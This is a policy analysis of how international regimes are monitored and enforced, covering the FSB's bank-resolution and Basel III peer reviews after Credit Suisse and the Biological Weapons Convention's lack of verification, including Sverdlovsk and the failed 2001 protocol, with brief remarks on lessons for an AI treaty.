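The FSB concluded in October 2023 that its framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the merger they chose. Foreign regulators had confirmed they were ready to support a resolution.

The Swiss authorities worried that imposing losses on bondholders days after the American bank failures would spread panic, and that customers would not trust a recapitalized Credit Suisse on its own. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter was also unwilling to make Switzerland the first country to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

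People disagree about how real the danger was. The FSB spoke to 13 large investors, who generally said that markets had expected a resolution and had seen the bank's problems as specific to it. Most of the foreign officials and private institutions interviewed by a Swiss expert group also thought a financial crisis less likely than the Swiss central bank and finance ministry did. But the investors gave their views in July, knowing that markets had calmed down, which the Swiss government could not have known when it had to decide over a weekend.

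The plan also left some legal issues unresolved. Under American law, converting bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, which the issuer must register unless an exemption applies. The SEC does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. SEC staff thought a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures in a weekend. FINMA expected to settle some legal and operational questions after the resolution had begun.

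The authorities might have avoided the worst of both options by putting Credit Suisse into resolution and selling it to UBS from there, with losses falling on shareholders first and then on creditors. But FINMA had not prepared to sell the whole bank this way, because the bank was so large and complex. The FSB now advises authorities to have more than one tool ready. Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in his speech *The evolution of the Bank's approach to resolution* that the Bank had drawn a similar lesson about the need for flexibility.

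The FSB's defence is accurate but too generous. Its rules were supposed to convince creditors that they, rather than the state, would pay for a bank's failure. Yet when Credit Suisse became the first G-SIB to fail since the reforms, the Swiss government had a complete plan for making creditors pay and chose to offer public support instead. Holders of more than CHF 50bn of debt designed to absorb losses took no losses. Other banks' creditors could reasonably conclude that a frightened government might do the same again. The FSB was also judging its own framework, in a report that needed approval from its Plenary, which includes the Swiss authorities.

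The merger made the original problem worse in one respect, because UBS is now larger. If UBS fails, Switzerland may not be able to find a bigger bank to buy it.

### How the FSB checks adoption

The prepared resolution would also have needed public money, at least as a loan until customers and lenders trusted the bank again. The FSB's Key Attributes address such funding, but before 2023 the FSB had given little attention to whether its members had arranged it.

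The FSB checks on its members in several ways. Members report on their own progress, and the FSB publishes a summary every year. In a thematic peer review, officials examine how all members have applied one standard, and in a country review they examine a single member. The FSB also draws on assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. For bank capital it relies on the Basel Committee, which tracks when each country issues its rules and then compares their content with the international standard.

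These checks leave large gaps, according to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), an interim report by a group under Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair. The yearly survey on bank resolution omits seven of the twelve Key Attributes, including the one on funding, although IMF and World Bank assessments had found funding gaps in several countries as early as 2018. In 2016, the FSB helped develop a method for assessing banking regimes against the full standard, but nobody had carried out such an assessment nine years later.

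The FSB published a peer review of emergency funding in 19 jurisdictions on 9 October 2026. Fewer than half had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. Only Hong Kong, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States complied fully. The reviewers rated Argentina and India non-compliant, and Switzerland and the EU's banking union "materially non-compliant", according to Portfolio's *Ezer sebből véreznek a bankválságkezelő mechanizmusok* (2026). Switzerland received that rating three and a half years after it had to create a funding facility by emergency decree.

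These ratings measure one kind of preparation, not the soundness of a country's banks, as Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı* points out. Their narrow focus is still useful. The FSB's previous annual report had found basic resolution frameworks "now mostly in place" (PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report*). Both findings can be true, because a country may have given its authorities the power to take over a bank without arranging the cash to keep it open.

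Adoption has been much better for TLAC. According to the FSB, by 2025 every member that is home to a G-SIB or an important host to one had issued the requirement, except Brazil. All the banks subject to the final minimum in 2022 met it. Regulators can check this requirement from a bank's accounts, whereas they can fully test a resolution plan only in a crisis.

### The delays to Basel III

The Basel Committee agreed on the last part of Basel III in December 2017. This part is mainly meant to limit how far banks can reduce their capital requirements by using their own risk models. The rules were due to apply from January 2022, but the Committee postponed them by a year because of the pandemic.

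In May 2025 about 70% of the Committee's members had implemented the rules or were about to, according to A&O Shearman's *Prudential Regulation In 2026* (2026). By March 2026 the figure was about 75%, and the rest had communicated their plans, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). Both figures overstate adoption because they include countries that had not quite finished and give the United States the same weight as a much smaller financial centre.

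The FSB listed the main gaps at the end of September 2025. In the table, market risk means losses on the securities and derivatives that a bank trades, and counterparty risk means losses on derivatives when the other party's credit weakens.

| Jurisdiction | What was missing |
|---|---|
| United States | Final rules and a timetable, after a 2023 proposal failed to win acceptance |
| United Kingdom | The rules were due to start in 2027 |
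| European Union | Market-risk rules were final but postponed |
| India | No steps on standard credit-risk or counterparty-risk rules; market-risk rules still in draft |
| Brazil | Market-risk rules postponed; no steps on counterparty risk |
| Argentina and Australia | No steps on market or counterparty risk |
| Mexico | No draft rules on counterparty risk or on two of the limits to banks' own models |
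| Türkiye | Most rules still in draft; no steps on counterparty risk |

The American delay matters most because American banks are large and because it also delayed Britain's rules. Britain postponed them from January 2026 to January 2027 to wait for more clarity about what the United States would do.

Adoption has been better for the 2010 rules, which most members have put in place, though often long after the deadline. The FSB credits the parts of the 2017 package already in force with helping to prevent a worse crisis in 2023. It also expects full adoption of Basel III to come nearly 20 years after work on it began, which makes the quick agreement after the 2008 crisis look much less impressive.

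### Crypto-assets

The FSB's newer rules for crypto-assets have had a similar reception. In 2023 it issued high-level recommendations for regulating crypto companies and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The recommendations call for the companies to be comprehensively regulated, give authorities access to their data, and clearly disclose risks to customers.

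Two years later the FSB reviewed 37 jurisdictions, including some non-members. It found significant gaps, and many countries had yet to act, according to CoinGeek's *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*. The EU had a full set of crypto rules in force in 2025, while Britain and the United States were still working on theirs in March 2026.

The FSB (2025) warned that uneven rules create opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses to operate from the country with the weakest rules. This is easier for an online crypto exchange than for a bank with branches and local depositors. But two years is a short time to pass financial legislation, and the non-members in the review had never agreed to the recommendations. International standards for crypto are also still changing. In March 2026 the Basel Committee's oversight body approved a review of parts of the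 committee's standard on banks' crypto-asset holdings, so a government that waited may have avoided having to rewrite some of its rules.

### The search for causes

The G20 asked for the Quarles review in 2025, under South Africa's presidency, because of fears that governments were losing interest in reform. The interim report that October described a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The FSB (2025) said it would shift its attention from making policy to getting members to carry out what they had already agreed.

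The interim report deferred analysis of the causes and included no new monitoring. Four senior officials from the FSB's Plenary helped Quarles, so the review was internal, but the group still published unflattering findings about the FSB's monitoring.

A second report followed in October 2026. The group found that the main causes of uneven adoption were national, such as differences in legal systems, market structure and the capacity to make policy, according to Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). It also blamed the FSB for not always taking these differences into account and for making some recommendations needlessly difficult or contentious. For new risks, it advised the FSB to start with broad principles and add detailed requirements as it learns more.

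This is reasonable advice for a technology that changes quickly, but the FSB's record gives only mixed support for it. Many countries have still not fully adopted the Key Attributes or the crypto recommendations, which are broad, while most members have adopted the far more detailed Basel rules of 2010. Timing may explain more than the level of detail. The FSB found that countries had gone furthest with the reforms agreed soon after the 2008 crisis, when political pressure was greatest. However, countries have also had longer to adopt these reforms. Broad principles also make peer review harder, because a government can more easily claim to comply when the standard does not specify what it has to do.

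## The ban on biological weapons and the Soviet programme that broke it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no equivalent of ICAO's audits or the FSB's peer reviews. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and then broke it on an enormous scale for more than fifteen years.

### Why governments agreed to a ban without inspection

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. Negotiators in the 1960s usually treated the two kinds of weapon as one subject, but on 10 July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. A government spokesman told the House of Lords that month that separate talks were more likely to make progress, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

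The Soviet Union objected that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. The United States sided with Britain. Many countries kept chemical weapons to deter others from using them, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, and would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals had none. Washington considered biological weapons an easier case. (The same history claims that neither side used biological weapons in the Second World War, which leaves out Japan's attacks on Chinese towns.)

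Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to declassified papers. He also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", because it lumped two different programmes together. President Nixon dropped the term in the U.S. Department of State's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), dated 25 November. That day he renounced biological warfare unconditionally and confined the American programme to defensive research, such as work on immunization. He renounced only the first use of lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons, so the United States could keep its stocks for retaliation. In February 1970 he extended the biological ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

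The United States lost little militarily by renouncing biological weapons. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle, because they act slowly and their effects are hard to control, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Few governments have similar doubts about the military value of AI, so negotiators of an AI treaty could not count on the same indifference.

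It also made inspection less important to Washington. A government that means to give up a weapon regardless can gain from other countries' promises even if it cannot check them. Britain did not think inspection could work. In 1969 its negotiator told the disarmament conference in Geneva that verification in the usual sense was "simply not possible" for biological weapons, because the agents were generally indistinguishable from those needed in medicine and a country could make them secretly in a small building. Feakes (2023), in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, quotes this speech and a later statement that the treaty relied from the beginning on national means of verification. In practice, that meant each government's own intelligence services.

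The Soviet Union dropped its objection in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. Their text was weaker than Britain's original in some important respects, including the investigation of alleged use. The UN General Assembly endorsed it by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and China called the treaty a "sham". Both joined in 1984.

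The treaty gave members nine months after it entered into force in March 1975 to destroy their weapons or divert the materials to peaceful purposes. American agencies certified to the president that they had complied, and the Soviet Union made an equivalent claim, but no foreign inspector confirmed either.

### A ban on purposes

Article I bans members from ever developing, making, storing or acquiring a biological agent or toxin if its type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic [preventive], protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

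The treaty does not list banned microbes. A laboratory may keep a dangerous one to test a vaccine, but it breaks the treaty if it keeps more than its peaceful work can justify. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, therefore describes the prohibition on biological agents as not absolute.

Lawyers call this test the general purpose criterion. It allows the ban to cover organisms that nobody had imagined in 1972 without amending the text. This is useful because an amendment to the BWC binds only the members that accept it. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, credits the breadth of the definition with helping the treaty survive half a century of scientific progress. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, advised against trying to list every possible agent, although it thought a few examples would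 help with verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bases its ban on purpose, but it includes lists of chemicals so that inspectors know where to look.

The drawback of a purpose test is that an accuser has to show what a laboratory is for. Giordano, who directs a research centre at the US National Defense University, writes that disputes have become arguments about interpretation, for example over when work on a new biological technique stops being peaceful research and starts to build the capacity for a weapon. A purpose-based rule for AI would have the same problem. A model that helps scientists design medicines may also help someone design a poison, and its developers can truthfully say that it helps design medicines.

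Governments disagreed from the start about which equipment the treaty covered. Switzerland reserved the right to decide this for itself, because hardly any equipment is useful only for biological warfare. The United States objected that no member should make such decisions alone. It proposed that the treaty cover an item only if its design suited it solely to a banned use or its makers intended it for one. According to the ICRC's guide, few items would meet that standard.

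Article I also does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol had already prohibited. The BWC's members declared in 1996 that their treaty effectively prohibits use as well, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

Five other articles do most of the remaining work:

| Article | What members undertake | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| III | Not to transfer banned items to anyone, or help any state or international organization to acquire them | Help to private groups, short of a transfer |
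| IV | To take the measures needed to prohibit and prevent banned activities on their territory | Which measures, and who judges whether they are enough |
| V | To consult one another and cooperate in solving problems | Any procedure or deadline |
| VI | To cooperate with any investigation the UN Security Council starts after a member complains | Whether the Council has to start one |
| X | To exchange equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes as fully as possible | How to reconcile these exchanges with Article III |

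Article X was meant to give countries without weapons programmes something in return for joining. It has caused disputes, because a government can cite Article III when it refuses to export laboratory equipment, and the buyer can cite Article X to object. In 2004 the Security Council partly filled the gap on private groups with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that stop non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons. Enforcement varies widely between countries.

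### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to fall ill with anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million now called Yekaterinburg. Anthrax mainly affects grazing animals and does not normally spread from person to person. People can catch it by handling infected animals, eating their meat or breathing in the bacterium's spores.

Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. Doctors who presented this explanation in the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. They attributed 79 of the cases to eating the meat and 17 to skin contact. The explanation had some basis, since anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution and animals south of the city did die of it that spring. Several American scientists who heard the doctors found the explanation plausible but wanted more evidence.

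Western newspapers had meanwhile reported an explosion at a secret military site and a thousand deaths, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. American intelligence agencies re-examined their satellite images from 1979 but disagreed about what they showed. In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Assessment*, a document from a White House file of March 1980, all but one of the agencies on an expert committee concluded that the site very probably still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented because it thought there was too little evidence of current production, though it agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks.

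Independent scientists could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues visited in 1992 and 1993 and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used interviews, gravestones, pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies and a list the government had drawn up to compensate families. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, which means the early newspaper figure was about fifteen times too high.

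The team knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of these locations were in a narrow zone about four kilometres long, running from a military microbiology facility called Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line.

The researchers could also work out the day of the release. Five patients lived and worked elsewhere in the city but had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19, which began on Monday 2 April. Between then and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the line of cases only on that Monday. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they ate it, rather than only in a strip downwind of a laboratory. The autopsies also indicated that the victims had inhaled the spores.

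The map places most people at their workplaces, which may understate how many fell ill because of where they lived, and the team conducted no interviews inside Compound 19. But neither weakness could plausibly explain a pattern that extends into the countryside and matches the wind on a single day.

Even so, the study showed only that anthrax had escaped from the facility. Officials there told the Russian press that they knew of no leak and that in 1979 they had been working on an improved vaccine, which Article I allows. Proving a breach of the treaty required evidence of what Compound 19 and similar sites were for.

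### The defectors and the failed visits

Insiders supplied that evidence. In the mid-1970s, around the time the treaty entered into force, the Soviet Union set up a huge research organization called Biopreparat under the pretence that its work was civilian. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a weapons programme whose size surprised Western intelligence. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a similar account.

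*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers on how Moscow reacted to Pasechnik's defection. In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Defence minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The foreign ministry backed down the next day and blamed "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

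The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the member of the Soviet leadership responsible for the arms industry, sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. That August foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons". Shevardnadze alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

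The protest led to visits. British and American experts toured Soviet sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. A Soviet team that included Alibek visited American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding a programme of its own until he saw the sites. The visits gave both sides useful information, although the BWC did not require either government to allow them.

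In April 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, ordered an end to offensive biological work. Russia acknowledged the Soviet programme that year in its yearly declaration to other BWC members. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and in May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. The chairman of his disarmament committee nevertheless cast doubt on that explanation and promised another investigation. Its results had not appeared when Meselson and colleagues published their study in 1994.

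In September 1992 Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on further visits, first to civilian sites and later to military ones. Teams visited civilian sites in all three countries in 1993 and 1994. Russia wanted access to Western drug companies in return for opening its own plants, and the three governments never agreed on terms for the military laboratories. The talks gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Foreign experts never entered the Russian military laboratories, including the one in Yekaterinburg.

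*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of precedents for AI agreements, concludes that the treaty could not detect the Soviet violation because it relied on members' own reports. This is right, but it leaves out the ten years between the Sverdlovsk outbreak and Pasechnik's defection. The United States asked Moscow about the outbreak in March 1980 and was told that contaminated meat had caused it. The United States had good reason to be suspicious but could not make the Soviet Union allow an investigation.

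### Accusations under Articles V and VI

In 1980 Sweden led an unsuccessful effort to add a permanent consultative committee to the treaty. Members did agree that any of them could call a consultative meeting of experts under Article V, and in 1986 they worked out the format in more detail. Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest. The United States denied it, and the members did not agree on a finding.

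Russia called the next meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The American and Ukrainian governments replied that the laboratories dealt with public and animal health, and that the American money came from a programme created after the Cold War to secure dangerous materials. Members met in Geneva in August and September to hear both sides. They could not agree on a conclusion, because their decisions require consensus, which had to include both Russia and the United States.

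Russia then made the first Article VI complaint in the treaty's history. It asked the Security Council to set up an investigative commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have included both the accuser and the accused. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate to investigate one. In the vote on 2 November 2022, only China joined Russia in favour. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

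A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto. The outcome reflects how little support Russia's evidence had won more than it reflects the design of Article VI. The design would matter if another government had a strong case against Russia, because Russia could veto an investigation of itself. The UN secretary-general can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with biological weapons, but not to inspect a laboratory suspected of making them.

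Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, argue that better detection technology will achieve little without an accepted way to request its use. They want the convention's members to agree on how to refer a complaint to the Security Council and how to investigate a suspect facility. Clearer rules would help in a dispute between smaller countries. Permanent members of the Council would keep their veto, but might find it harder to justify blocking an agreed procedure.

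Governments publish most accusations without using either procedure. The US State Department has claimed in its yearly arms control report since 2021 that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programmes in breach of the treaty. It has also raised concerns about the activities of China and Iran. Russia denies the charge and makes its own against the United States. The public version of the American report gives little of the evidence for its conclusions, so outsiders can't check them.

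Such claims have a mixed record. Most American agencies were right about Sverdlovsk in 1980. But in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, and American investigators found none after the invasion. A treaty that depends on national intelligence also depends on other countries trusting the government that supplies it, and the United States lost much of that trust over Iraq.

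### Whether the ban made a difference

In *Biological Weapons Convention*, the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) counts 189 member states and credits the treaty with a strong norm, a shared expectation that no country should have these weapons. Giordano also thinks the norm matters immensely, but neither source offers a way to measure it.

The best evidence for the norm against biological weapons is how governments behave when they violate it. Nuclear powers parade their missiles and publish doctrines for using them, but no government openly defends having biological weapons. The Soviet leadership kept hiding its programme even while Gorbachev promoted openness in other fields. Secrecy makes such weapons less useful, because an army cannot easily train with a weapon whose existence its government denies, and a weapon that rivals do not know about cannot deter them. Still, a government might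 hide a programme to avoid sanctions or keep a military advantage, so secrecy alone does not prove that officials felt any stigma.

Closed weapons programmes are weaker evidence of the BWC's effect than they seem. The United States gave up its biological weapons more than two years before it signed the treaty, and Britain ended its offensive work in the 1950s. After Nixon's announcement, Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any. France banned them under domestic law in 1972 without signing the treaty. These governments might have renounced biological weapons even if the treaty negotiations had failed, although a treaty makes it harder for their successors to reverse the decision.

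The ban did not deter some governments that wanted such weapons. South Africa joined in 1975 and started a secret programme in the 1980s, which it closed as apartheid was ending. Iraq signed in 1972, built biological weapons, and ratified only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors exposed that programme using powers the Security Council had imposed on Iraq after the war. No BWC body has ever had such powers. Other violations may have gone undetected.

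The absence of biological attacks by armies since 1945 is also hard to credit to the treaty. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons, yet Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s. It then did not use its biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, perhaps because it feared American retaliation or doubted that they would work. Such doubts had made the ban easy to negotiate, and they would have discouraged some governments from using biological weapons even without it.

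The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed and would have been no better armed without it. This weakens the harsher criticism that an unverified ban rewards cheats, which rests on the Soviet Union having expanded its programme while its main rival had none. The treaty gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for their protest in 1990, after Pasechnik had told them what to ask about. It probably also made programmes harder to hide and easier for a defector to discredit, but this did not stop the Soviet Union, which was willing to accept the added difficulty and risk.

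## Fifty years of argument over biological inspections

In 1969 Britain dismissed the inspection of biological weapons as impossible, but the Gulf War of 1991 made many governments want to reconsider. Iraq's biological programme had caused alarm during the war, and negotiators were finishing a chemical weapons treaty with detailed inspections. At a review conference that September, BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint".

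### What the experts found

VEREX met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Governments could carry out some of them from a distance, for example by exchanging declarations, surveying scientific publications and studying satellite images. Others needed access to a site, where inspectors might interview staff, audit records, take samples or install monitoring instruments.

The experts found no single measure that could reliably tell permitted work from a weapons programme, but they expected combinations of measures to work better. For example, a visitor to a vaccine plant can compare the declaration with the equipment, the equipment with the production records, and the records with a sample from the tank. A false account goes undetected only if all of these match. According to Revill and colleagues, VEREX concluded in September 1993 that such combinations would strengthen the convention.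 It also acknowledged that some of the technology had shortcomings or was not yet on the market.

VEREX did not estimate how often any combination would catch a violator, so both supporters and sceptics of inspection could cite its report.

### The draft protocol

In 1994 BWC members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The group met for 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001, and the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth chaired most of them. The proposed protocol covered verification, definitions, better confidence-building measures and peaceful cooperation under Article X, though people often call it a verification protocol.

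The verification part had three main elements. Members would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, their vaccine plants and some of their work with dangerous microbes. Staff of a new international organization would have paid short, announced visits to a random selection of the declared sites. If a member suspected a breach, it could have asked for clarification and then for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or a particular facility.

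By 1997 the group was working on a "rolling text" with disputed wording in square brackets. Revill and colleagues counted more than 1,200 pairs of brackets in the last version. Members still disagreed on matters of substance, including how investigations would work and what cooperation the richer members owed the others. In 2001 Tóth offered a compromise text without the brackets, hoping members would accept it before that year's review conference.

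### Why the United States refused

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the compromise on 25 July 2001. The George W. Bush administration thought the protocol would be ineffective and did not believe further drafting could fix it.

Its main argument was that visits would miss violations. A government would leave a secret weapons laboratory off its declaration, so visitors choosing from the declared sites would never see it. Staff at a declared site would have time to clean up before an announced visit. Supporters replied that the visits would still make cheating harder. A government that hid weapons work in civilian institutes, as the Soviet Union had, would have had to declare some of those sites and explain them to visitors, or risk someone noticing that they were missing from the declaration.

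The United States also worried about false alarms. Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, two of which hide weapons work. If they detect the weapons work 80% of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent site 5% of the time, they can expect one or two correct suspicions and about 50 false ones. Nobody knows the real error rates, but false suspicions will outnumber correct ones whenever violations are rare and inspectors make even occasional mistakes. Supporters could reply that a suspicion only leads to more questions, and that most innocent laboratories could answer them. That works if governments treat the questions as routine, but it is hard to imagine the United States and Iran doing so with each other.

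American drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would steal commercial secrets. A production strain or a fermentation method can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and a visitor may learn much about either from a short tour. The government had a similar worry about biodefence, because research on how to protect soldiers from anthrax also reveals where the protection fails. No draft could have fully satisfied both these concerns about secrecy and the American objection that visits would not work. The compromise text would have let the host decide how much visitors saw on a routine visit, which answered most of the concern about secrecy but strengthened the other objection by making the visits less informative.

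The secrecy of American biodefence was a problem for other countries. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment available on the open market. American officials described both projects as defensive, and the factory supported their argument that a small plant is easy to hide. But the United States would surely have been alarmed to discover the same projects in Russia, and declarations might have somewhat reassured other governments about the American ones.

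### The other doubters

According to Revill and colleagues, other major powers shared some of the American concerns. In May 2001 China, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka jointly asked to return to the rolling text, with its bracketed passages, instead of Tóth's compromise. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" and spoke of increasing confidence in compliance.

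These governments could let the United States take the blame, and many of them criticized its decision. It is impossible to tell how many would have ratified a protocol that opened their own laboratories to visitors. Still, the American refusal ended the negotiations because the group worked by consensus. Guthrie (2025), who writes daily reports from BWC meetings, points out that the other members could have carried on without that rule, as several wanted. A protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotechnology industry but given the remaining members some experience of visits.

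At the review conference that December, the United States tried to end the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and members suspended the meeting for a year. Afterwards they met annually to discuss subjects such as national laws and laboratory security, but did not negotiate anything binding.

### What chemical inspectors can count

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The chemical treaty has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), only four more than the BWC.

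OPCW inspectors had something to count from the start. Governments declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, and inspectors checked their destruction, which the United States completed in July 2023. The treaty also lists chemicals that companies must declare if they handle more than certain amounts. Inspectors can then check a plant's accounts:

expected stock = opening stock + production + purchases − use − sales

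If a plant starts the year with 20 tonnes of a listed chemical, makes 100, uses 70 and sells 40, it should have 10 tonnes left. If inspectors find only four, the owner has to explain what happened to the other six.

This method hardly works for microbes, because they multiply. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes doubles 48 times in a day, so one cell could become about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) if its food lasted. A government could destroy its stock before an inspection and regrow it later from one frozen vial. Even if inspectors found the vial, it would prove little, since a vaccine laboratory may need the same organism.

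Inspectors can sometimes measure growth medium, the nutrients for growing bacteria, instead of the microbes themselves. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors compared Iraq's imports of growth medium with what its hospitals could have used, and found that about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. But this took the inspectors four years, even with the powers the Security Council had given them, and a country with a large drug industry could hide 17 tonnes much more easily than Iraq.

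Politics helped the chemical treaty too. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, believes chemical companies accepted inspections partly out of "historical guilt" about their industry's role in chemical warfare. Biotechnology companies had no such history and never accepted routine inspections.

Chemical inspections have serious limits, even though chemical stocks can be counted. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped to destroy. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. Inspectors had checked only what Syria declared, and it had kept some weapons back. The treaty allows any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Governments may not want to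 reveal their intelligence, or may fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, and they would have the same concerns under a biological protocol.

### What the BWC has instead

BWC members introduced confidence-building measures in 1986 and expanded them in 1991. Each year governments are supposed to report on their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks, relevant laws and any past weapons programmes. No one checks the reports, and a government that sends nothing faces no penalty.

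Until about 2020, fewer than half of the members took part in the exchange in a typical year. Participation then reached a new high in each of the six years to 2025. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 members (62%) had taken part that year, according to Guthrie. Higher participation does not show that the reports have become more accurate. The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

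The Implementation Support Unit, which organizes meetings and collects the reports, had three staff in 2022, and that year's review conference agreed to add a fourth. The OPCW has about 500. In August 2025 the unit estimated that a proposed new group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year for 20 days of meetings. Guthrie puts this at roughly 30% of the BWC's yearly budget, which implies a total of about $2 million.

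Outside the BWC, the UN secretary-general can investigate alleged attacks with chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly set up this mechanism in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. The secretary-general has no permanent inspectors and draws on a list of experts and laboratories that governments have offered. Any UN member can ask for an investigation and no country can block one from starting, but the experts still need access to the site of the attack. In 2013, a team sent to Syria under the mechanism confirmed that sarin had been used near Damascus. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism on a large biological attack, where the experts would first have to rule out a natural outbreak.

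### The working group created in 2022

The 2022 review conference put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. It created a working group to find ways to strengthen the convention in areas including laboratory rules, emergency assistance, verification and finance. It also asked the group to work out the details of two permanent mechanisms, one to review developments in science and the other to promote the cooperation that Article X promises. Poorer countries particularly want help with biotechnology, so delegates now treat the two mechanisms as a package and have even rearranged paragraphs to make the texts match.

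| Session | Result |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | One member blocked a plan to set up the two mechanisms early |
| August 2025 | Members discussed a combined draft and a new group on verification |
| December 2025 | No final report; members had agreed on about half the text |
| February 2026 | Extra session, to continue work on the draft |
| August 2026 | Members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally |
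| 7–11 December 2026 | Last scheduled session |

The group decides by consensus, so one government can block the other 188. In December 2024 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, wanted to recommend a special conference that could establish the mechanisms without waiting for the next review conference. UNODA records that one member objected but does not name it. Guthrie identifies it as Russia, whose reading of the group's mandate almost no one else shared. Guthrie (2024) writes in *Fifth Session closure* that Meyer's response the next day was the angriest speech he had heard in international diplomacy.

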